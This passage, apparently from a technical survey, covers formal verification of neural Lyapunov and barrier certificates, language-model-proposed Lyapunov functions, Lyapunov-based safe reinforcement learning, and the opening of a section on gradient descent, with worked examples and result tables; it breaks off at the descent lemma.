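Moving a sampled state uphill on V(f(x)) − V(x) finds violations quickly, but it cannot prove that there are none. A verifier can prove this by bounding the expression over whole regions. For example, if x' = −x + x³ and V = ½x², then V' = −x² + x⁴. For x between 0.2 and 0.8, −x² is at most −0.04 and x⁴ is at most 0.41, so V' is at most 0.37. This bound is too loose to prove descent because the two terms reach their maxima at opposite ends of the interval. Splitting the interval into quarters gives tighter bounds.

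| Interval | Upper bound on −x² | Upper bound on x⁴ | Upper bound on V' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.35 | −0.040 | 0.015 | −0.025 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | −0.123 | 0.063 | −0.060 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | −0.250 | 0.179 | −0.071 |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | −0.423 | 0.410 | −0.013 |

All four bounds are negative, so V falls throughout the interval. This method, called branch and bound, computes a bound on each piece and splits the pieces where the bound is inconclusive. Bound-propagation verifiers such as α,β-CROWN carry bounds through a network layer by layer and run on graphics processors.

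Chang, Roohi and Gao used a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which searches for a state that violates the condition. If the solver reports that none exists, the condition is proved. One such solver, dReal, also handles sines and exponentials, but its answer can be inconclusive when a slightly weakened version of the query has a solution.

Mixed-integer programming suits networks built from the function max(0, y), known as ReLU. Suppose that y lies between −l and u, with l and u positive. The program introduces a variable a that is either 0 or 1 and requires

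y = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ ua, 0 ≤ s ≤ l(1 − a).

If a = 1, then s = 0 and z = y. If a = 0, then z = 0 and y is not positive. Either way z = max(0, y), so the encoding is exact. With k neurons that might be on or off, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations to consider.

### The excluded ball

Branch and bound can fail at the equilibrium. In the same example, the bound on V' over the interval from 0 to w is 0 + w⁴, which is positive for every w, so the piece that touches the origin never passes, however often the verifier splits the interval. Solvers with a numerical tolerance have a related problem because V' tends to zero near the equilibrium. Many proofs for verified controllers therefore exclude a small ball around it.

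Such a proof does not establish asymptotic stability. For the system x' = 0.01x − x³ with V = ½x²,

V' = 0.01x² − x⁴,

which is negative wherever |x| > 0.1. A verifier that excludes a slightly larger ball would approve V, yet the origin is unstable and every other state settles at 0.1 or −0.1. The check proves practical stability, meaning that the state ends up within a known distance of the equilibrium and stays there. In continuous time the state may still leave the excluded ball, but it cannot leave the smallest sublevel set of V that contains it. If V lies between c₁‖x‖² and c₂‖x‖² and the ball has radius r, this set extends at most √(c₂/c₁)r from the origin. For the damped spring's V, that is 2.62r.

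The linear part of the system can help to fill the gap. Hu and colleagues trained a controller to hold an iron ball at a chosen height. The solver dReal proved the descent condition away from the equilibrium, and the eigenvalues of the linear part, with real parts of at most −7.48, showed that the equilibrium itself is exponentially stable. But an eigenvalue test covers only some neighbourhood, which may be smaller than the excluded ball. In the system

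x' = −x(x² − 0.01)(x² − 0.0025),

the origin passes the eigenvalue test and |x| falls wherever it is above 0.1. Between 0.05 and 0.1, however, the state moves outwards and settles at 0.1. A complete proof needs a local region of attraction large enough to contain everything that the verifier left out.

### From two state variables to eight

Verification time has limited the size of these systems since 2019. In 2021 Hongkai Dai, Benoit Landry and colleagues applied mixed-integer programs to discrete-time systems whose dynamics were themselves a neural network. In 2023 Junlin Wu, Andrew Clark and colleagues extended the method to other nonlinear dynamics. Lujie Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) and Zhouxing Shi and colleagues (2026) instead used bound propagation with branching.

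Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, reduce the number of splits by using tighter bounds. They restrict how steep the network V can be, which yields explicit limits on its second and third derivatives. With these limits, the slope and curvature at the centre of a box bound V over the whole box. A bound that uses only V's value at the centre has an error proportional to the width of the box. Adding the slope makes the error proportional to the square of the width. In the worst case, the number of boxes needed to check n variables to accuracy δ grows like (1/δ)ⁿ without the slope and (1/δ)^(n/2) with it. For six variables and δ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that is 10¹² boxes without the slope and 10⁶ with it.

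The table shows average times for checking the descent condition of a two-layer V.

| System | State variables | dReal | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 16 minutes, but over an hour in two of four runs | 0.7 seconds |
| Wheeled robot on a circular path | 2 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Third-order system | 3 | 2 minutes, but over an hour in three of four runs | 1.3 seconds |
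| Pole on a cart | 4 | Over 4 hours | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Over 6 hours | 8 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | Over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

Part of the gain comes from hardware, since dReal does not use a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, the new method needed 89 seconds for the pole on a cart and nearly two hours for the quadrotor. α,β-CROWN finished the descent check for the pendulum in 4.4 seconds but stopped with numerical or internal errors on the other systems.

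Wei and colleagues also certified larger regions. For the pendulum, with angles up to ±π and angular velocities up to ±3 radians per second, they certified 72% of the state space, compared with 29% for the method of Chang, Roohi and Gao and 23% for a standard linear controller. For the wheeled robot, the figures were 62%, 44% and 51%, in the same order.

These proofs also exclude a ball around the equilibrium, of radius 0.3 for the pendulum. This matters little, because the model includes a disturbance that never stops, so the state could not settle exactly at the equilibrium anyway. The algorithm also accepts a condition once it has computed the smallest margin to within δ, so the inequality may fail by up to δ. This error is harmless as long as the required rate of descent is larger than δ.

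*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a ReLU network V is linear on each of many flat-sided pieces of the state space. On each piece V takes its smallest value at a corner, so checking the corners proves that V is positive. The gradient of V is constant on each piece, so V' is a fixed linear combination of the components of f, and branch and bound only has to handle the nonlinearity of f. The paper applies this method to x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, the system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A candidate with eight neurons splits the square [−10, 10]² into 16 pieces. The check finds violations in ten of them and returns these as counterexamples for further training.

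The test is exact, but the number of pieces can grow rapidly with the size of the network. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the verification problem is co-NP-complete. One state that violates the conditions is therefore enough to refute a candidate quickly, but no known algorithm can confirm every valid candidate in polynomial time.

### Functions that are positive by construction

A verifier has less to do if the network's design already makes V positive. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compared several designs in discrete time:

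- An ordinary ReLU network g gives V = g(x) − g(0), which is zero at the origin but may be negative elsewhere.
- Taking max(0, g(x) − g(0)) and adding a small multiple of the distance from the origin makes V positive. They also tried this with a convex network in place of g, and with the squared distance.
- A PLNet, named after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz, gives V = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖². The network G can neither shrink distances by more than a factor μ nor stretch them by more than a factor ν, so V lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖².

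They also included an ordinary quadratic function, V = xᵀPx, for comparison.

Training a controller and V together from random starting values often fails. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore first trained the controller to imitate a linear one, then fitted V to that controller, and finally trained both together. Throughout the last two phases, they searched for states where V rises and added them to the training set.

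The verifier divides the state space into rectangular cells. In each cell, α,β-CROWN computes linear upper and lower bounds on the next state. A mixed-integer program then finds the largest value of V(f(x)) − V(x) that these bounds allow. If this value is negative, V decreases on every step that starts in the cell. The test never accepts an invalid V, but it may reject a valid one because the bounds include some next states that the system cannot reach. Designs with a squared term require a quadratic program, which usually takes longer to solve.

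The next task is to find a sublevel set that the system cannot leave. A continuous-time trajectory must cross the edge of the verified region X to leave it, but a discrete-time trajectory can jump over the edge. Ledesma Martin and Pauli surround X with a shell wide enough to contain every state outside X that one step can reach from X. They choose c below the smallest value of V on the shell. A step from a state in X with V ≤ c lowers V further, so it cannot land in the shell and must end in X.

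Training covers only a limited region, so the true region of attraction may be larger. Without further training, the verifier checks successive square rings around X and stops at the first ring that fails. The final sublevel set must fit inside the enlarged region.

The table gives the average certified area over five runs, before and after this expansion. The pendulum's initial region was the square from −12 to 12 in angle and angular velocity, with an area of 576. The other system is a vehicle following a circular path, and its initial region was a square with an area of 36.

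| Form of V | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after | Vehicle, before | Vehicle, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network plus distance | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Convex network plus squared distance | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary network plus distance | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

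The PLNet clearly did best on the pendulum, and it passed verification after one round of joint training in every run. But on the vehicle, the plain quadratic function ended with more than twice the area of any network. The quadratic function also took less total time on both systems. On the pendulum, it took 159 seconds, compared with 259 for the PLNet. The pendulum test is fairly easy because the motor's maximum torque is about eight times the largest torque gravity exerts.

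Much of the PLNet's advantage may come from the shape of its sublevel sets. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 1, the sets are nearly round, so a large one fits into the verified square. In a separate run, the certified area for the pendulum was 1,511 with these values and 232 with ν = 16. If the bounds are too tight, V could be unable to follow the system's motion, and training would then fail.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the origin and state that this does not establish asymptotic stability. A state that starts in one of the areas in the table provably comes close to the equilibrium, and under further conditions it stays close.

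### Large systems made of similar parts

A convoy of 50 vehicles has far too many state variables for a single check. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each vehicle i its own function Vᵢ, which depends only on that vehicle's state. They require

Vᵢ(next state) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ‖dᵢ‖,

where the sum runs over vehicle i and its neighbours, and dᵢ is the disturbance that acts on vehicle i. For each vehicle, the weights γᵢⱼ must add up to at most 1 − ε.

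Let W be the largest of all the Vᵢ. The right-hand side is at most (1 − ε)W plus the disturbance term, so without disturbances W is multiplied by at most 1 − ε at every step. For example, if each vehicle has weight 0.5 on itself and 0.4 on the vehicle in front, W falls by at least 10% per step. With disturbances of size at most d, W eventually falls to about 10ψd or less. This bound does not depend on the number of vehicles, so it rules out stop-and-go waves that grow without limit as they travel down the convoy.

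Each condition involves only one vehicle and its neighbours. If two vehicles have the same dynamics and the same kind of neighbours, one check covers both. Zhou and colleagues used this to train and verify a convoy of 50 vehicles in about 18 minutes, including 47 seconds of verification. Treating every vehicle separately exceeded the four-hour limit. A convoy of ten took about the same time as one of 50, because it contains the same types of vehicle. A power network with 50 inverters also took about 18 minutes, and a formation of 20 drones took about 20 minutes.

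In simulation, the convoy's original controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, let a large, slow disturbance grow by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. With the verified controllers the factor was 0.993, so the disturbance shrank slightly. The guarantee for the real vehicles also depends on an error bound for the learned model. Zhou and colleagues measure that error on a grid and assume a known limit on how fast the true dynamics can vary between grid points.

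### Formulas from transformers and language models

A short formula is easier to check and understand than a network. In 2024 Alberto Alfarano, François Charton and Amaury Hayat trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read a system's equations and write down a Lyapunov function. Solved examples are scarce, so they generated many of them backwards, starting from V. For V = x₁² + 2x₂², whose gradient is (2x₁, 4x₂), one can take

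x₁' = −2x₁ − 4x₂h, x₂' = −4x₂ + 2x₁h,

with any function h of the state. The terms with h cancel in V', which is −4x₁² − 16x₂². With a complicated h, the equations give little hint of V, but the generator knows the answer. The drawback is that systems built in this way may not resemble those that engineers meet.

A transformer of this kind has to write the coefficients as well as the terms. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, separate the two tasks. Their language model proposes only a list of terms, such as x₁e^(x₁), x₁ and x₂². V and V' are linear in the coefficients, so a convex program can fit these to sampled states. In this example it finds

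V = x₁(e^(x₁) − 1)/6 + x₂².

If none of 50 proposals works, a local search adds, removes or swaps terms. Fu and colleagues also used solutions from this search as further training data. Their model is small, with about two billion parameters, and training took 7.4 hours on one graphics card.

They compared SLyM with six other programs, each with 300 seconds per system. The table includes the best program of each other type.

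| Method | 600 generated systems | 109 published examples |
|---|---|---|
| SLyM | 326 (54%) | 92 (84%) |
| SOSTOOLS, sums of squares | 174 (29%) | 68 (62%) |
| Transformer of Alfarano, Charton and Hayat | 141 (24%) | 41 (38%) |
| ANLC, neural networks | 77 (13%) | 63 (58%) |

A third of the generated systems are not polynomial, and SOSTOOLS could not be used on those. Of the other 400, SOSTOOLS solved 174 and SLyM solved 218. The generated systems come from the same families as much of SLyM's training data, which favours SLyM over methods without training. The published examples are a better test in this respect, although a pretrained language model may have been trained on textbooks that contain some of them.

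Much of the gain comes from having the model propose only the terms of the function and fitting the coefficients separately. The trained model solved 297 of the generated systems this way, but only 153 when it had to write complete functions. Refitting the coefficients of the older transformer's answers raised its total from 141 to 263.

Some of the answers are simpler than the published ones. For the system

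x₁' = −6x₁ + 2x₂, x₂' = 2x₁ − 6x₂ − 2x₂³,

the textbook V is the sum of the squares of the two right-hand sides. SLyM found V = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴. Since x₁³x₂ + x₁x₂³ is never more than x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, this function satisfies V' ≤ −16V − 8x₂⁶.

Some accepted answers lack a proof like this. Fu and colleagues check candidates formally, with interval methods and SMT solvers, and numerically, with dense sampling and searches for violations. Their totals include both kinds of check. They require only V' ≤ 0, which proves stability but not convergence.

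### Proofs checked by a proof assistant

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) accepts only complete proofs. A language model proposes a certificate and, if needed, a controller. LLM2Cert turns the requirements into separate statements and sends each one to SMT solvers or to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step. If a check fails, the model receives the counterexample or error message and may revise its proof or propose a new certificate, but it cannot weaken the statement.

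One of their examples asks for safety:

x₁' = x₂ + u₁

x₂' = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). Both inputs must stay between −1 and 1. The language model proposed the barrier B = 1 − x₁² − x₂² and the inputs uᵢ = −xᵢ/(1 + xᵢ²). B is positive at the start and negative in the unsafe disc, so it remains to show that B' > 0 on the circle B = 0. On any state,

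B' = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −½ and ½, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. So B' ≥ 0.3 on the circle, which means the system can never cross it from inside.

SMT solvers proved the simpler requirements but not this one. The cosine and the unbounded state space ruled out all but one solver, which ran out of time. The language model's Lean proof, which follows the argument above, succeeded on the third attempt, after two errors in how it used existing lemmas.

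Cao and colleagues verified 81 of 105 problems (77%) this way, compared with 60% when the model had one attempt and no feedback. SMT solvers alone could not finish the proof for 22 of the 81. The problems cover stability, regions of attraction, invariant sets and safety, and 25 have five or more state variables. All use the exact conditions, with no excluded ball and no approximation of sines or exponentials. The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because a wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false certificate.

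### Scale and strength of proof at the end of 2026

The table compares the approaches using the results above.

| Approach | Scale reached | What a success establishes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of squares | Few variables, or low degree | Exact descent, once someone has ruled out rounding errors | Size of the matrix; a suitable polynomial V may not exist |
| Neural network and verifier | Eight state variables; 50 agents if they are alike | Usually descent outside a small ball | Verification time |
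| SLyM | 92 of 109 published examples | A formal proof for some systems, numerical evidence for others | Choosing the right terms |
| LLM2Cert | 81 of 105 problems, some with five or more variables | An exact proof by solver or Lean | Finding a certificate and finishing its proof in time |

The two success rates for language models are not directly comparable, because the problems and the standards of acceptance differ. Together they suggest that software can now handle most examples of the kind that appear in the control literature, but SLyM failed on nearly half of the generated systems, most of which have only two or three equations. SLyM uses a small model, so its results don't show what the strongest language models could do. The undecidability results mean that no program can solve the problem for every polynomial system.

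When the controller is a neural network, the main difficulty is bounding the network within the closed loop, and a short formula for V does not remove it. The choice of method depends on the structure of the system. Zhou and colleagues certified 50 vehicles in minutes because the system had repeated parts, whereas Wei and colleagues needed more than nine hours for a single robot arm with eight state variables.

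## Can a reinforcement learner be held to a descent condition?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes the cost or reward of each, and improves its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state. It aims to minimise total cost over time, or equivalently to maximise total reward. A designer can force such a learner to satisfy a descent condition if a suitable Lyapunov function V is known and the model's errors have a known bound. Most recent methods instead learn V from samples and penalise violations of the condition, which does not by itself prove that the condition holds. A verifier can sometimes prove this afterwards, but so far only for small systems.

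### Why discounting breaks the link

A learner usually estimates a value function V(x), the total future cost from state x under its policy. Without discounting, this is the cost-to-go, which falls at each step by the cost of that step. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the value function of any deterministic policy, optimal or not, is a Lyapunov function if the cost and the value function meet certain conditions.

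Most learning algorithms, however, multiply a cost k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The value function then satisfies

V(x) = ℓ(x, u) + γV(x⁺),

where ℓ is the cost of the current step and x⁺ is the next state. Take the system x⁺ = 2x + u with cost x² + 10u² and γ = 0.2. The optimal value function is V = Px², where P solves P² + 9P − 50 = 0, so P ≈ 3.88. The optimal policy is about u = −0.14x, which gives x⁺ ≈ 1.86x. The state grows without bound, and V grows 3.44-fold per step. The discounted total is still finite, because each step's cost counts for only a fifth as much as the one before, and 0.2 × 3.44 is less than 1. Control is expensive now, and the policy largely ignores the damage later.

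Rearranging the equation for V shows when descent returns:

V(x⁺) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ(x, u)]/γ.

V therefore falls exactly when the current cost exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). In the example, the current cost is about 1.21x² and (1 − γ)V(x) is about 3.11x², so the condition fails. With the same costs, the optimal policy stabilizes the system and V falls once γ exceeds 10/21, or about 0.48.

*Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for linear systems x⁺ = Ax + Bu with cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu and discount factor γ. An older test requires Q − (1 − γ)P to be positive definite, where V = xᵀPx. This test leaves out the input cost, and in the paper's example it is met only for γ above 30/31. The paper's relaxed test adds the term γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP, which lowers the example's threshold to the true value, 10/21.

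With more state variables, V may rise at some states even though the closed loop is stable. In a two-state example, de Brusse and colleagues find that V itself falls only for γ of at least 0.97, while their relaxed test proves stability from 0.30 upward. The closed loop is stable for every γ below 0.02 or above 0.12. At γ = 0 the policy applies no input, and this system is stable on its own, but a policy that gives the future only a little weight destabilizes it. To certify every stable case, they add to γV a further quadratic term, which may be negative in some directions as long as the sum is positive.

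A similar condition covers random systems in continuous time. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) shows that if the running cost is at least (ρ + η)V − d, where ρ is the discount rate, then V changes at an average rate of at most −ηV + d. V then falls on average wherever it exceeds d/η.

Setting γ close to 1 is not always the best remedy. De Brusse and colleagues note that a small γ lets a learner work with limited data. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) finds that discounting makes the value function smoother, which limits the effect of model errors. When the optimal policy is unstable, de Brusse and colleagues therefore compute a stabilizing policy with only a slightly higher value of the cost function.

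### Offering only actions that descend

The simplest way to enforce descent is to choose V first and remove every action that doesn't lower it. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if every available action either reaches a target set or lowers V by at least Δ > 0, the system reaches the target from a state x within V(x)/Δ steps, rounded up. This holds however the learner chooses among these actions, even if it is untrained, badly trained or acting at random.

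They tested this on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the controller has to swing it back and forth. In their units, the pendulum has energy 0 when hanging at rest and 2 when balanced upright, so V is 2 minus the energy. The learner chose between a stronger and a weaker control law, both of which pump energy into the pendulum, and kept each choice for up to one second. Once the energy reached 2, the motor switched off and the pendulum rose to the top by itself.

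Perkins and Barto compared this learner with three others that had more freedom. The table shows its performance in test trials, with learning and exploration turned off. Trials stopped after 900 seconds.

| Available control laws | First ten tests that reached the top | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that raise energy | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
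| The same two, plus constant torques | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torques only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torques and a balancing law, with no automatic switch-off | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

Only the learner restricted by the descent condition reached the top in every trial, and its longest test took 35.2 seconds, but it ended up slowest. The pendulum's energy changes at a rate equal to the torque times the angular velocity, so it rises slowly whenever the pendulum is reversing direction. A faster strategy brakes briefly to shorten the reversal, but braking lowers the energy and so violates the descent condition.

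In the second row, the learner would eventually succeed during training with probability 1, because random exploration would at some point produce enough energy-raising choices in a row. Once exploration stopped, the learner could settle into a cycle that never reached the top, and some test trials ran out of time.

### Expanding a certified region while learning

Perkins and Barto's guarantee holds only if the designer already knows how each action affects V. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) removed this requirement for a fixed controller by estimating its region of attraction from experiments that never leave the region. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to a policy that changes during learning.

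Their learner starts with a rough model, a V, and a policy that is known to be stable near the equilibrium. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point, estimates the error of the rough model. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. At each point of a grid, compute an upper confidence bound on the next value of V.
2. Find the largest sublevel set in which this bound is below V(x) at every grid point, by a margin that covers the states between grid points.
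3. Among the actions that would keep the next state in this set, try the one whose effect on V is most uncertain.
4. Update the model and the policy with the result.

If the confidence bounds hold everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ, then with that probability every certified set lies in the true region of attraction and no experiment leaves it. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their algorithm eventually explores at least as much as a learner that starts from the same safe set and knows the next value of V to within a chosen error. The grid test can't pass very close to the equilibrium, so any guarantee there has to come from what is known about the initial policy.

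They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum, using a rough model with too little mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

The experiment had a weaker guarantee than the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical confidence bounds too cautious and replaced them with bounds of two standard deviations. These hold with high probability at any single state, but that doesn't guarantee that they hold with high probability at every state simultaneously. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used the learner's value function as V, justifying this with an identity that omits the discount factor. The example with γ = 0.2 shows that such a V can rise, but the algorithm checks descent separately and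 would then fail to certify a region. The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables.

### A budget for expected harm

Some safety requirements limit accumulated harm instead of excluding certain states. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that end after a finite time and require the expected total of a harm signal d(x) to stay within a budget d₀. A learner chooses one action at a time, whereas the budget covers the whole run. Their Lyapunov function L turns the budget into a condition on each step:

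d(x) + E[L(x⁺)] ≤ L(x), with L ≥ 0 and L(x₀) ≤ d₀.

L(x) is the harm budget left at state x. Any policy that satisfies the inequality at every state keeps the expected total harm at or below L(x₀), because at each step L falls in expectation by at least the harm done in that step.

Chow and colleagues construct L from a baseline policy that stays within the budget, spreading the unused part of the budget evenly over the run. Suppose the baseline hits 2 obstacles on average in a run of 60 steps, and the budget is 5. Each step then gets an extra allowance of (5 − 2)/60 = 0.05. L(x) is the baseline's expected number of future hits plus 0.05 times its expected number of remaining steps, so L equals the budget of 5 at the start. At each state, a new policy may choose actions that make the expected next value of L at most 0.05 higher than it would be under the baseline.

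The new policy becomes the next baseline, and the procedure repeats. When the model is known exactly, every policy in the sequence stays within the budget, and none performs worse than the one before. The sequence may stop short of the best policy, and Chow and colleagues prove optimality only when the baseline is already close enough to the best policy.

In the experiments, an agent crossed a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. With a known model, safe policy iteration stayed within the budget at every obstacle density and achieved good returns. The usual alternative, which adds to the objective a weighted penalty for harm, began to exceed the budget as obstacles became denser. Other safe methods stayed within the budget but hardly improved on the baseline.

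Chow and colleagues also trained neural networks without a known model, using either the agent's position or an image of the grid as input. They started from random policies, so early policies could be unsafe, but once training found a safe policy, all later ones stayed safe. They observed this in their experiments, but the proof does not guarantee it because L was only an estimate. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) adapts the method to continuous actions.

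Even the exact guarantee applies only to an average. A policy that hits no obstacles in 90% of runs and 50 obstacles in each of the other runs meets a budget of 5 per run.

### Learning V along with the policy

When no Lyapunov function V is known, a second neural network can learn one during training. Its loss penalizes sampled steps on which V rises, and a similar penalty in the policy's objective discourages actions that make V rise.

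Early versions could use only data from the current policy, because a step taken by an older policy shows how V changes under the older policy. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, let V depend on the action as well as the state so that the learner can reuse old data. For a recorded step from x to x⁺ under an old action u, they compare V(x, u) with V(x⁺, π(x⁺)), where π(x⁺) is the action the current policy would take at x⁺.

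They added this to soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, and trained it on a simulated pendulum. Over ten runs of 100,000 steps, the modified algorithm earned the highest reward of five algorithms and learned fastest. Its Lyapunov function V violated the descent condition less often than those of two earlier methods, but some violations remained along the simulated trajectories.

A loss of zero does not certify stability, contrary to what Gill and Constantiescu suggest. Even if the basic version of their loss is zero at every state, V may be zero everywhere. For training, they require V to fall at a minimum rate μ, which excludes this solution, but that loss can't reach zero at the goal because V can't fall any further there.

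Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, train V on sequences of steps. For exponential descent at rate α per step, they penalize V if, after k steps, it exceeds (1 − α)ᵏ times its starting value. They also label each state in a sequence by whether its distance from the goal is within the bound

‖x_k‖ ≤ √(c₂/c₁)(1 − α)^(k/2)‖x₀‖,

where V should lie between c₁‖x‖² and c₂‖x‖². The labels tell the network which data are consistent with exponential stability. The bound allows for detours. With c₂/c₁ = 4 and α = 0.1, a state may be 1.18 times as far away after ten steps as at the start, but no more than 0.70 times as far after twenty.

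Zhang and colleagues report that their method outperformed both standard algorithms and earlier Lyapunov-based ones on six simulated tasks, four of stabilization and two of tracking a moving target. They acknowledge that their learned V has no formal guarantee.

### Adapting a trained policy at test time

Retraining may be impractical once a policy is in use. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a way to change a policy's behaviour without changing its parameters. The policy is a transformer trained on recorded trajectories, and it continues the sequence of states and actions in its prompt. It also includes a learned model of the environment, so it can generate imagined trajectories.

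The SAS method assigns each state-action pair an energy that is high if the trained policy rarely visits the pair. It generates several trajectories from the starting state and picks the one with the lowest peak energy. A short segment of this trajectory becomes the prompt for a second batch. SAS then picks the trajectory from that batch with the most steps on which a Lyapunov function based on the energy doesn't rise, and uses a segment of it as the prompt for the real run.

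Han and colleagues tested SAS on 12 simulated navigation tasks, with the limit on harm scaled to 1. Adding SAS to a policy trained with harm data lowered average harm from 1.18 to 0.895, with almost the same reward. The number of tasks over the limit fell from nine to three, though harm rose slightly in three tasks. For a simulated humanoid trained on expert data, the share of runs that ended early in failure fell from 20% to 10%. A one-legged hopper trained on mediocre data failed in every run, with or without SAS.

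A theorem bounds the probability that the selected trajectory leaves a low-energy region, but that trajectory is only a prediction from the learned environment model. The theorem doesn't bound the model's error, so the bound may not hold in the real run. Low energy also indicates only that a state is similar to the training data, which doesn't make it safe. Han and colleagues say the method works without data on harm because the expert recordings mostly stay in safe places, and they list the dependence on the dataset as a limitation.

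### Verifying a learned V afterwards

A V that satisfies the descent condition on samples certifies nothing, however many samples there are. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) provide a strong test case in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*. They obtain V by adding a learned correction to a trained policy's value function. Their multi-step descent condition requires a weighted average of the next M values of V to be below its present value.

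For linear systems, both changes help certify policies trained with discounting. For the system x⁺ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², the optimal policy is stable when the discount factor γ exceeds 1/3. An earlier one-step test, which adds a quadratic correction to the value function, proves this only for γ above 0.809. A two-step version lowers the bound to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3.

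Long and colleagues then trained certificates for policies that swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with M = 15 and M = 20. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart. If the million samples were independent, we could be 95% confident that violations fill less than about three millionths of the state space. Because the cart has four state variables, a region that small could still be a box 4% as wide as the state space in every direction, and a trajectory could get stuck there.

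A verifier can check the learned V afterwards, which addresses this objection. Long and colleagues did this for three other systems, using α,β-CROWN. They trained the controller and V together and fixed the weights of the average in advance. The table gives the size of the certified region for different values of M.

| System | State variables | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
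| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

Looking further ahead more than doubled the pendulum's region but enlarged the quadrotor's by only 10%. It also slowed verification, because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state.

These controllers were trained to be verifiable. The swing-up policies came from ordinary reinforcement learning and passed only the sampled test. Long and colleagues say that verifying such policies together with learned weights remains computationally difficult, and they have not yet applied the method to humanoid robots or dexterous hands. For comparison, the robot arm that Wei and colleagues verified has eight state variables.

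## Does the training of a neural network follow a descent condition?

Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors on the training data. If the steps are small enough for the curvature of the loss, every step lowers the loss. Real training often takes larger steps, so the loss rises on some steps but falls over longer spans. There is no complete theory of why this happens. When two networks train against each other, there may be no overall descent, and their weights can circle forever.

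### The descent lemma

The state of the system is the list w of all the network's weights, and ℓ(w) is the loss. Gradient descent follows the rule

w_{k+1} = w_k − η∇ℓ(w_k),

where η > 0 is the step size. In the limit of tiny steps this becomes w' = −∇ℓ(w), and the chain rule gives ℓ' = −‖∇ℓ‖². The loss then falls wherever its gradient is not zero.

A finite step can overshoot. Suppose that the curvature of ℓ, its second derivative along any straight line, is at most L. Then for any step d,

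ℓ(w + d) ≤ ℓ(w) + ∇ℓ · d + ½L‖d‖².

Substituting d = −η∇ℓ gives the descent lemma:

ℓ(w_{k+1}) ≤ ℓ(w_k) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇ℓ(w_k)‖².

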